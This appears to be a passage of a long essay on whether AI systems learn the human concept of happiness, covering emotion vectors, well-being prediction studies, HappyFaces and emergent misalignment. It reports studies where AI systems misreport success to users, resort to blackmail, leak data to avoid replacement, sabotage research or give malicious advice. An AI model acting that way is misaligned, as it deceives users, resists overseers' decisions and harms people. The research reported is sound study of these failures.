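In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) measured how easily this kind of training leads a model to follow another person's opinion instead of the truth. A pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to pick the correct solution from pairs of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The character's opinion reduced the model's performance more than extra punctuation or a change of tense in the chosen solution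 did. In another test, most methods sorted public statements by political leaning even when the prompt was about factual accuracy.

No method was reliable across the tests, and combining several only partly helped. This measures sycophancy in a model before any chat training, so it does not show how often a chatbot of 2026 flatters its users. But it suggests that models can learn to side with someone through pretraining alone.

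### Better labels

Using many raters helps with mistakes that differ from person to person. If three raters each mislabel 10% of photographs independently, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but if the same posed smiles fool all three, it is still wrong 10% of the time. Li and Cai prove more generally that disagreements among supervisors can reveal how their errors differ but not an error they all share. ChatGPT's users are a very varied group of raters, but enough of them apparently liked being agreed with that their variety didn't cancel out this preference.

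Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the shared errors. Builders could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better, so that the learner gains less from copying a rater's quirks. A second AI could point out how the rater might be wrong, and the rater could then decline to judge. Builders could also find the few examples that most push the learner towards the human simulator and relabel them more carefully. In practice, the researchers would train many reporters on different data and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. For happiness, these methods work best where a careful person could spot the mistake, as with a forced smile that shows signs of anger. They help much less with a smile that would fool everybody.

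Delaying the judgement gives people time to discover what they could not see at first. OpenAI said in its initial statement about GPT-4o, quoted by Willison (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A traveller who praised the booking assistant would think differently at the airport. But a later rating can also be wrong. In another setting that Williams and colleagues built, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the chatbot again after they had decided. Those who tried it gave higher ratings because they enjoyed it at first and the harm had not yet appeared, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. A longer delay also gives a machine more time to influence the rater. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two, but training was so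 unstable that this is weak evidence either way.

Outcome data doesn't depend on the rater's opinion. An airline's records show whether a ticket exists, and a chatbot rewarded according to those records would gain nothing by lying about it. Even a few accurate labels can help. In the linear case that Li and Cai study, the number of labels needed to decide how far to trust each supervisor depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on the size of the student. With ten supervisors, there are at most nine such differences.

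Feelings have no equivalent of the airline's records. Sleep, health and whether someone comes back the next day are also proxies, and a person can return every day to something that makes them miserable. That leaves people's own reports, and a learner trained on those might learn to predict the report instead of the feeling. That would be a smaller error than copying an observer, since people usually know when their smile is forced. But some people will say they are fine out of politeness, and a good enough learner would predict those polite answers too.

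## What language models have learned about happiness

A language model first learns about happiness from ordinary text with no happiness labels, whereas Hibbard's machines would have learned about it from recordings that people had labelled. During pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next word in a passage, and training adjusts it to give more probability to the word the author wrote.

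Representing feelings helps a model predict the next word because feelings affect what people say and do. Suppose a character in a novel smiles all through her leaving party, tells everyone she is fine, walks out to her car and cries. A model that represented only the smile might give "cries" a probability of 5%. One that also represented her sadness might give it 20%, which saves two bits. In the invented example used earlier, the concept of happiness took up 2,100 bits. Two bits saved on each of 1,050 such words would offset that, and pretraining text contains far more of them.

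Text also records things that a photograph of a face leaves out. Novels describe what smiling characters privately feel, and people write in middle age about what they regret from their twenties. But representing feelings helps a model only where those feelings affect the text, so it learns happiness as people write about it. People write much more about weddings and heartbreak than about uneventful days when they were content.

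### Whether other minds would share the concept

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has a more general reason to expect machines to learn human concepts. He calls it the natural abstraction hypothesis, an abstraction being a summary that leaves out detail. As Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) and the discussion under it set it out, the hypothesis makes three claims:

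- To predict what happens far away from a system, a learner needs only a small part of the information in a full description of it.
- The short summaries that hold this information are the concepts people ordinarily use.
- Many different kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same summaries.

A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but their exact positions soon stop making any predictable difference outside the box. Temperature, pressure and volume are enough for most purposes, so any learner with limited memory has a reason to use them. The concept of a tree is a similar summary, and networks trained only to predict their data often end up with a single neuron, or a simple pattern across a few neurons, that responds to trees.

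If the hypothesis holds for happiness, a learner needs far fewer labels than the counting argument suggests. Wentworth thinks natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set, so a mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but there is no second natural concept that is only slightly different. He thinks this is how people can learn a word from a few examples. A learner choosing among 1,000 natural concepts could find the right one with ten labels, if each label ruled out half of the remaining concepts.

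The main objection is that some human concepts may depend more on human beings than on the things they describe. One reader of Wentworth's post found the hypothesis more plausible for "trees" than for "justice", which probably owes a lot to innate social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. Happiness could be like justice. Many people refuse to count a permanently drugged life as a happy one, and a learner without their instincts might not distinguish such a life from an ordinarily contented one.

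Another reader pointed out that even humans can fail to share concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators track their progress by imagining a reference island and following its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought the island was an emergency refuge, although it was sometimes entirely imaginary. The navigators also had great difficulty with Western maps.

Wentworth replied that a mind's needs and values affect which abstractions it uses, but not which ones are available. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they would recognise it as a distinct thing if they moved somewhere cold. Another reader doubted that the available abstractions form a discrete set, since a small change in a learner's values or senses ought to change its concepts slightly.

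The objection has a better answer for language models. The reader who raised "justice" also noted that an otherwise unnatural concept becomes useful for prediction once influential agents use it, and Wentworth agreed. People choose jobs and leave marriages partly because of what they think happiness is. Their concept therefore helps a model predict them, however peculiar its origins. This answer depends on training with human behaviour or text, so it hardly applies to a machine trained only on labelled faces.

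In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth guessed that there was a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. In a later comment on *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Implications and Evidence*, he narrowed the claim to the things people care about and raised the estimate to at least 85%. He was less sure about human values themselves, because they differ so much between cultures. A mood seems a good candidate for a natural abstraction, since it affects so much of what a person does. The judgement that someone's life as a whole is happy looks more like a value.

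### Happiness inside Claude

Early work on machines and wellbeing relied on labels. *How Would the Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika et al., 2022) collected people's emotional responses to tens of thousands of videos, along with judgements about which of two videos was more pleasant. Networks built to recognise actions could learn to predict both, though imperfectly. The labels described the viewer's feelings, so a smile on screen helped the networks only as far as it affected the person watching.

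A year later, researchers looked for knowledge of human utility, roughly how good or bad a situation is for someone, that a language model already had. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023), they took embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a text, and reduced them to a few main dimensions without using labels. They extracted some knowledge of utility from these dimensions. When they kept just one dimension, they needed labels only to determine which end of it was good.

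The most detailed study so far is from Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model when they began. They worked in five steps:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. They had Claude write paragraph-long stories in which a character feels each emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion.
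3. They recorded the activity inside the network as it processed each story, and averaged it from about the fiftieth word onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
4. They averaged over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. The result is a list of numbers called an emotion vector.
5. They recorded the activity on emotionally neutral text, found the main ways in which it varied, and removed those from the vectors.

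To illustrate step four, suppose the activity were just two numbers. If happy stories average (5, 3) and all the stories together average (2, 3), subtracting gives a "happy" vector of (3, 0). The second number drops out because it is the same whatever the emotion. Happy stories might also differ from the others in ways unrelated to emotion, and step five removes some of these differences. The researchers think some probably remain, though their main findings also held without step five. They scored each new text by how closely the direction of its activity matched the vector's.

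The emotion words here are labels used to find concepts that Claude already has. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, describes the vectors as inherited from pretraining. Later training made the "broody" and "reflective" vectors more active and the "enthusiastic" vector less active.

A vector built from stories might respond only to emotional words, so the researchers wrote messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, a user's daughter has just taken her first steps, and in another, a dog has died after fourteen years. The "happy" and "proud" vectors responded more strongly to good news, while the "sad" and "afraid" vectors responded more strongly to loss and danger.

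They also changed the meaning of a message while keeping almost all of its words. In one version, a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose varies. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. In a second version, which is close to the case of drugged pleasure, the user feels great, has no more pain and wants help getting more of the drug. The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers of the network when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000. The user sounds equally cheerful both times, so a rule that counted cheerful words could not tell the two messages apart. The researchers attribute the difference to the model's assessment of the situation, and it does not mean that Claude represented the user as unhappy.

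Another pair of messages describes a couple planning an anniversary party with friends and live music. In one, things between them have been really good lately, and in the other, really hard. Both messages describe the party in the same words, and a photograph of it might show the same smiles in both cases. The early layers processed the description almost identically, but in the later layers the "happy" vector was less active for the struggling couple, even during the words about the party.

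A character's hidden feelings were harder to find. The researchers trained a separate classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed their emotion, concealed it or talked about something else. In test dialogues where the emotion was hidden, the classifier picked the right one out of 15 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little emotional content. They suspect it had learned quirks of its training dialogues, like the tank network in the legend. The researchers did find a separate representation for characters who stay outwardly calm when anger would be normal, so Claude has some information about concealed feelings.

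The original vectors are also "local", meaning that they represent whichever emotion matters for the current stretch of text and do not track how one person feels over time. The "happy" vector therefore matches a pleasant moment better than it matches satisfaction with a life.

These tests show that the vectors correlate with emotions in text. To find out whether the vectors have any effect, the researchers used steering, which means adding a vector to the network's activity while it runs. They had Claude choose between every possible pair of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating used for chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, a gain of 212 points means that an activity chosen half the time would now be chosen about 77%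 of the time. Steering with other vectors changed how often an early version of the model resorted to blackmail in a test, so the concepts can affect behaviour too. The researchers say that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

This is impressive evidence of breadth. A single vector responds to both a baby's first steps and a marriage going well, and its response to the same party changes with context. Claude has learned something much richer than faciness. But the situations are all plausible and the messages are in fluent English. A test closer to Yudkowsky's scenario would search for the text that most activates the "happy" vector, then check whether anyone in it is happy. Asking a chatbot about molecular smileys would prove little, because people have discussed them online for twenty years and the right answer is probably in its training text.

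### When the wording becomes unfamiliar

The dose test changed the meaning while keeping the words. A robust concept should also survive rewording that preserves the meaning. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with truth, which researchers had already found they could detect inside language models.

Researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones on subjects such as cities and animals. They then added typing errors and stray punctuation to the statements, reordered the words the way Yoda does in *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They also negated some, which swaps true and false. They trained new probes for each alteration, so a drop in accuracy meant that true and false had become harder to separate inside the model, not that an old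 probe had failed to adapt.

They measured how unfamiliar a statement was by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(word i, given the words before it))

N is the number of words and word fragments that the model processes. If a model gives every word a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8, the same as if each word were picked from eight equally likely ones. Text unlike anything in pretraining has a higher perplexity.

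The probes for Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, scored a random true statement above a random false one at least 96% of the time when the statements were simple and in their original wording. That figure fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues found the same decline with three ways of probing, on four sets of statements and in all the model families they tried. It also appeared when they kept only the questions the model had answered correctly. Larger models were not more robust, and the amount of pretraining text about a topic did not explain why the decline was smaller for some topics.

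The largest of these models had 70 billion parameters, well below the leading systems of 2026, and some of the alterations also test other things, such as how well the model knows French. Happiness may also differ from truth, because a person's feelings usually leave several traces in a text, while a false statement can look just like a true one. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about the emotion vectors. A representation of truth can look almost perfect on familiar sentences and weaken when the wording is odd, so the "happy" vector's success on fluent messages does not establish that it would work on strange ones. Researchers could check by making the same alterations to the messages about first steps and anniversary parties.

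### Predicting how satisfied people are

Emotion vectors concern feelings at a given moment, but Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, tested how well language models predict people's satisfaction with their lives as a whole. They took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey. For each person, they wrote a short profile with facts such as age, education, job, income, health and how free the person felt, then had a model predict the person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10.

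For comparison they fitted ordinary regressions, which learn how much weight to give each fact. The preprint, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, gives the average errors:

| Method | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Regression | 1.37 |
| GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B | 1.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, the least accurate model | 1.80 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku came between the other models. The gap between Gemma and the regression is 0.43 points, or about 31%. But the regression was trained on the satisfaction scores of 80% of the sample, about 51,200 people, while the language models had no access to those scores. The best two language models were only 0.2 points behind the regression, using what they had learned from text.

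The pattern of the errors is more worrying than their average size. Predictions were worst for the least satisfied people, who are the ones a machine meant to make people happy would most need to recognise. The models also gave too little weight to income and to feeling free, and too much to unemployment and poor health. Three of the four gave too much weight to education, which made little difference in the survey once the other facts were taken into account, although people talk about it as a mark of success.

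The models missed most of the differences in satisfaction between countries. After adjusting for people's circumstances, actual satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, while the models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of that level, and Llama's within 0.2. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were considerably more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, but the models' estimates showed no such difference, or even a small one in the opposite direction. Errors also tended to be larger in poorer countries with less internet access, which presumably supply less of the training text. This gives some support to the objection to natural abstractions, because the models seem to have learned one fairly uniform account of what makes a life satisfying and applied it everywhere.

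When the researchers told Claude that average satisfaction in sub-Saharan countries is typically lower than elsewhere, its estimates for four of those countries moved closer to the real figures, though a gap remained. Its predictions for countries the message had not mentioned also changed.

An earlier experiment in the same study tested whether the models understood the concept or only followed similarities in language. The researchers invented things that no survey has covered, such as listening to unicorn voices every day and having a dinosaur companion. They put fabricated research papers in the model's prompt, reporting that one of these raised life satisfaction and the other lowered it. They also placed five statements between the two that the papers did not cover, including hearing whispers from fairy friends and keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. They reasoned that a model should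 change its prediction only for the two things it had evidence about.

GPT, Gemma and Llama changed their predictions gradually along the series. The gradient reversed when the papers reported the opposite effects, and papers on unrelated subjects produced no gradient. Claude's predictions shifted in the same direction, but too little to be statistically significant. Pataranutaporn and colleagues concluded that the models rely on surface associations between words rather than conceptual understanding.

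That conclusion seems too strong. A sensible person who believed the papers would probably extend them to similar cases. If unicorn voices make people more satisfied, fairy whispers might too, and it is reasonable to guess that a dragon works like a dinosaur. Doctors reason this way when they expect a new drug to share the side effects of related drugs. In this experiment, statements with similar wording also had similar meanings, so we can't tell from the results which similarity the models were using. To separate the two, the researchers would need statements such as "she lost her keys" and "she lost her sister", which share most of their words but differ in meaning, and "her sister died", which means much the same as the second. The Tylenol messages are built this way, and Claude's internal activity followed their meaning.

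The errors in the survey are better evidence of a shallow grasp, since a model that had absorbed how people talk about success would be likely to overrate education. But overrating education is a mistake about what causes satisfaction, and someone can know what satisfaction is and still misjudge how much of it a degree brings.

GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were also small, cheap models, and all four are now well behind the leading systems. It is unclear whether a stronger model would still understate the differences between countries.

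### Choosing between two lives

A newer study had much more favourable results. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave people and GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model, the same pairs of life stories. Each story describes a person's work, family, friendships, hobbies, income and death over several paragraphs. The researchers started from 28 stories and randomly varied details such as income and age at death. The people chose which life they would prefer for themselves. After exclusions, the analysis covered 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population.

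Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time and different ones 39% of the time. The correlation between their choices is the difference, 0.22. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first, which are correlations of 0.33 and 0.36. So GPT-5.4's choice is a better predictor of a random American's choice than another American's choice is.

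The model could match people's choices more often than another American does without understanding people better than they understand one another, because the other American was choosing for himself or herself, not guessing what anybody else would want. Suppose 71% of people choose the first life in a pair and 29% choose the second. Two random people then agree in 0.71² + 0.29² = 59% of cases, while a machine that always names the more popular life agrees with 71% of people, because its answers don't vary with individual taste or carelessness.

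When people saw the same pair of lives again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answered as if at random in about 30% of cases, and that an average of 80% actually preferred the same life in a pair. They also estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's true preference for 86% of the pairs when it answered immediately and 92% when it reasoned first. The margins of error for both figures include 100%.

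GPT-5.4 also matched people on how much different things matter, measured by how much extra income would make up for other features of a life. When the model answered without reasoning first, people's valuations of the 28 stories as wholes accounted for 84% of the variation in its own. Its valuations of a longer life and an easier job were within 50% of people's. When it reasoned first, it predicted individual choices better but put far too much weight on living longer. The researchers ran the model before publishing any results, so its answers could not have come from them.

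When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it had a clearly superficial habit of favouring whichever story came second. This bias was about five times as strong as people's slight preference for the first story. The model did no better when the researchers told it a person's age, family situation and attitudes to money, risk and long life. It seems to have learned what Americans typically want, but much less about how their wishes vary.

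The two studies look contradictory, but they set very different tasks.

| | Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Abdel Haq and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | How satisfied a person says they are | Which of two lives a person would choose |
| What it has to go on | A list of facts about the person | Two detailed life stories |
| Whose answers | 64,000 people in 64 countries | 2,907 Americans |
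| What it has to beat | A regression fitted to the survey | One other person's choice |
| Models | Four smaller, older ones | GPT-5.4 |

In the first task, a model has to judge how a stranger feels about their life, with much of the relevant information missing. In the second, it has to judge what people value and is given nearly everything relevant. The second task is also limited to one country, which produces a great deal of training text, and its standard is easier to meet because the model is compared with one other person, who is a noisy guide. The choice of model probably matters too. Both studies tested GPT-4o mini, and Abdel Haq and colleagues found that it matched people's preferences less well than GPT-5.4 did.

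People may choose a longer or richer life and be no happier in it, and a model that predicts their choices will copy any such mistakes. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they cannot yet tell whether the model has learned what people want or the biases they share. Still, choices between whole lives come closer than faces or moods to the kind of happiness people would endorse on reflection. The stories describe recognisable lives with jobs, families and hobbies, but the same method could include a life spent on a euphoria drug and compare GPT-5.4's choice with the majority's. People may be too divided on that question, though, for the majority's choice to count as the right answer.

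## Getting the system to use the intended concept

GPT-5.4 can often tell which of two lives most Americans would choose, but this ability does not make it help anyone live that life. A system may represent happiness accurately without using that representation to decide what to do. Alignment researchers often describe this as the difference between knowing and caring. In this sense, a system "knows" what happiness is if it contains a representation that sorts cases correctly, and it "cares" about happiness if its choices depend on that representation. Neither word implies that the system has feelings.

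In Williams and colleagues' experiment, ratings had trained a booking assistant to report success, so knowing more about airlines would not have made it honest about a failed booking.

### Whether a clever machine would correct its own goal

Hibbard's charge of contradiction suggests that if a machine clever enough to be dangerous understands "make people happy" better than its builders do, they need only tell it to do what they mean.

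The usual reply is that the builders have to set the goal while the machine is still simple. They could tell it to adopt human values once it understands them, but they would still have to give it a test for what counts as human values. If the test is slightly off, the machine may later become intelligent enough to find the mistake and predict exactly how its builders would object, but its goal would give it no reason to correct the mistake. A chess player can understand that her opponent wants to win without trying to help him. Experience tends to correct false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but a wrong goal need not lead to anything the machine would count as a failure.

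Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, took Hibbard's side. He thought the smiley scenario assumed that the machine, once it had reached a conclusion, could not consider that its reasoning might have gone wrong. He called this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argued that a superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities can be mistaken and that its design may contain errors. If its programmers told the machine in the scenario that its plan was one of those errors, it would have to answer that it didn't care. Loosemore found it incoherent to call such a machine intelligent.

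A commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion of his argument, replied that the machine could be entirely humble about its beliefs but would not doubt its goal. Suppose the goal is to make people's brain chemistry resemble a set of recorded examples. The machine can doubt its measurements, its theory of the brain and its plan, but all of those doubts concern how to produce the resemblance. The programmers' complaint is evidence about what they wanted, which is not part of the goal.

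Loosemore also discussed "checking code" that would make the machine consult its programmers before acting. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to ask first would rewire anyone before asking. It would gain from doing so if it earned a point for every "yes", but not if it treated "no" as a reason to stop. Getting the machine to respect refusals rather than collect approvals is the same kind of problem as getting it to pursue happiness rather than smiles.

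The commenter seems right about any machine with an explicit, separate goal. But Loosemore also argued that such machines are a poor guide to the future. He contrasted them with swarm relaxation, in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Goals in such a system would depend on a lot of context, and no single faulty statement could ruin them. He noted that nobody had built a logical machine with anything near human ability, whereas there were about seven billion humans, whom he counted as swarm relaxation systems. He expected a logical machine to notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself as a swarm relaxation system.

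Present systems are closer to Loosemore's picture than to the logical machine. No line of code specifies a language model's goal. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights, and the same weights store the model's knowledge and determine its behaviour. Hibbard's builders would have installed a motive in a machine that understood almost nothing, but a language model learns about happiness in pretraining, before anyone trains it to act in a particular way. Its builders therefore have to make its behaviour depend on a concept it already has, rather than define happiness for a simple machine.

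That is a much better starting point, but it is not the self-correction Loosemore predicted. The booking assistant was a neural network, and it did not work out that lying to travellers defeats the purpose of a booking service and then correct its behaviour.

### Smiling faces with words on them

The experiment closest to the original dispute used pictures of smiling and sad faces. The company Aligned AI released the dataset, HappyFaces, in 2022 and described it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each picture shows a face with the word HAPPY or SAD written across it. In the labelled pictures the word always matches the face, so the labels fit both recognising the expression and reading the word. Since the word is more prominent than the expression, an ordinary network might well learn to read the word instead.

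| Face | Word | Labelled pictures | Unlabelled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | HAPPY | yes | yes |
| Not smiling | SAD | yes | yes |
| Smiling | SAD | none | some |
| Not smiling | HAPPY | none | some |

The algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for the word and one for the expression. It can use the unlabelled pictures but isn't told which of the four combinations of word and expression each one shows. A person then classifies a conflicting picture, such as a smiling face marked SAD. That answer settles which classifier the builders wanted, and so how to classify every later picture, whereas with only one classifier it would just be one more label.

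The final test contains equal numbers of all four combinations, and a score of 0.75 is close to chance. An algorithm can score 0.75 by learning only the word and using it for both classifiers. The word classifier is then always right and the expression classifier is right half the time, so the average is (1.00 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.75.

The task gets harder as conflicting pictures become rarer. One of Aligned AI's methods scored 0.925 when conflicting pictures made up 10% of the unlabelled set. The best average score across the range from 0% to 30% was 0.903.

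The company compared its methods with DivDis, an algorithm from *Diversify and Disambiguate*. DivDis trains several classifiers that all fit the labels, pushes them to give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled data, and then uses a little extra information to choose between them. It works best when the word and the expression conflict in about half the pictures, because the word then reveals nothing about the expression. When only 10% conflict, requiring independence forces errors. If one classifier reads the word perfectly, and there are equal numbers of HAPPY and SAD pictures, a fully independent second classifier will disagree with it on half of them. But the true expression disagrees with the word on only a tenth of the pictures, so the second classifier must be wrong about at least 40%.

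One reader of the announcement thought the HappyFaces benchmark was really about clustering. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, use the labelled ones to identify the two groups where word and face match, and then assign the other two groups in both possible ways. This would require no special ability to handle unfamiliar data. The reader also pointed out that a system prepared for every possible split would need more than two classifiers. Another reader asked how to stop entrants from cropping the pictures so that one network saw only the text and the other only the face, and was told that this would be cheating because it uses a person's knowledge of what the features are. The first reader replied that a buyer of a real safety system would want it to include as much of that knowledge as possible. Aligned AI agreed, and described HappyFaces as a toy model of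 a tool that would assist expert engineers.

HappyFaces also requires less than Hibbard's proposal. It separates a smile from a written word, and both are visible in the picture, whereas the feeling behind a smile often isn't. The method also needs examples of the conflict, and in Yudkowsky's scenario no molecular smileys exist until the machine can make them. Aligned AI eventually wanted an algorithm that could detect the ambiguity from a single picture, or even from one it had only predicted. A machine with that ability could ask about molecular smileys before making any.

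### Features the network already has

A network that relies on the wrong feature may still contain the right one. Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks that had learned a shortcut had often learned the intended feature too, and that retraining only the last layer could make them use it.

The last layer of a classifier usually computes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers have extracted. Suppose a HappyFaces network has one feature for the word and one for the expression, each worth +1 or −1, and its last layer computes

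score = 3 × word + 1 × expression.

Suppose a network judges whether a person is happy from a word written on the picture, with a weight of 3, and from the face, with a weight of 1. A smiling face marked SAD scores 3 × (−1) + 1 × (+1) = −2, so the network classifies it as "not happy". The builders then freeze everything except the two weights and retrain those on pictures where the word is right only half the time. The word no longer helps predict happiness, so its weight falls towards zero. If the weights end up at 0 and 2, the same picture scores +2, although the network has learned nothing new about faces.

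This takes little compute, but the builders need labelled examples in which the shortcut fails, so they must already suspect the shortcut or happen to have collected varied data. The earlier layers must also still represent happiness. That is more likely in a large pretrained model, because representing emotions was useful in many ways during its training, before it saw any happiness labels.

### Narrow training with broad effects

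Fine-tuning can also connect a language model's behaviour to a concept nobody intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When a user asked for ten quick ways to get money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers also made models broadly misaligned, even though a single number for each answer can't convey much detail about how to misbehave. Wang and colleagues concluded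 that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into separate features, here about 2.1 million. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after the bad training and tested each by steering. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that steering single features in open models could produce misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for the origins of these features, they found many stories about villains and domination.

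Surprisingly, the models trained on bad advice about cars also behaved badly on other subjects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which the general solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one, judged by its efficiency and stability. One possible reason is description length. Suppose that after pretraining, the rule "answer like a villain" takes 20 bits to state, and limiting it to cars takes another 30. If all the training examples are about cars, both rules fit them equally well, and the learner favors the shorter one. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow alternative by training a model on risky financial advice under different learning schedules, which vary the size of the adjustments as training proceeds. They found no version that fitted the advice as well and behaved markedly better on other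 subjects.

Other experiments make the effect look less universal. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two became broadly misaligned both times, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps, and was still no worse on unrelated questions than a copy trained on secure code. Across the seven runs that produced broadly misaligned models, stopping at the last safe checkpoint would have kept an average of 93% of the coding skill.

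It seems odd that a model should find the easier solution second. Perhaps it learns most of the coding patterns first, and moves to the broad rule only as further training removes the remaining errors. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that misalignment mostly grew as the training error fell. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalisation as contested, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

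If narrow training can accidentally activate a broad bad concept, builders might be able to use it to activate a good one. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fully suppressed the misalignment by training it on about 200 harmless examples. But the model, GPT-4o, had already been trained extensively in good behaviour, so the examples may have restored that behaviour rather than taught it. *An Emergent Mirage* describes experiments in which an almost immediate recovery depended largely on the length of the responses.

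A concept that is broad and easy to learn can also be the wrong one. A few hundred kind replies fit "care about this person's happiness", but they fit "sound caring" and "say what raters like" just as well, and all three concepts are broad.

### Teaching the reasons

Builders can influence which broad concept a model takes from ambiguous examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same chats, which expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Those preferences could come from a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or a taste in cheese. Before the chats, the researchers trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by affordability and the other on documents that explained them by American values. The first copy then favoured cheaper items in art, transport and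 fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect.

The same combination worked in a more serious test. In it, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can try to prevent this by doing harm, for instance by leaking company information. The table gives the share of runs in which the model behaved badly.

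| Model | Starting rate | Demonstrations with written reasoning | Documents, then demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Training on documents alone fell far short of training on documents and demonstrations together. This is roughly what we would expect if knowing what someone wants is different from caring about it. The model learns what its builders want and why from the documents, and the demonstrations train it to act accordingly.

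Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that including reasons in the demonstrations also helps. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it behaved badly 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down similar chances reduced this only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A set of conversations a tenth of the size worked equally well, even though the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. This result depended on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the document describing its intended values, the rate was 19%.

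The equivalent for happiness would be labels with explanations. "Not happy, because she is smiling for the camera" excludes rules that "not happy" alone would allow. But a model can learn explanations without acting on them, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorise a document about its values without internalising it. It is also much easier to check whether a model avoids blackmail than whether it cares about someone's happiness, so success on these tests is only indirect evidence about the latter.

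### A game about a coin

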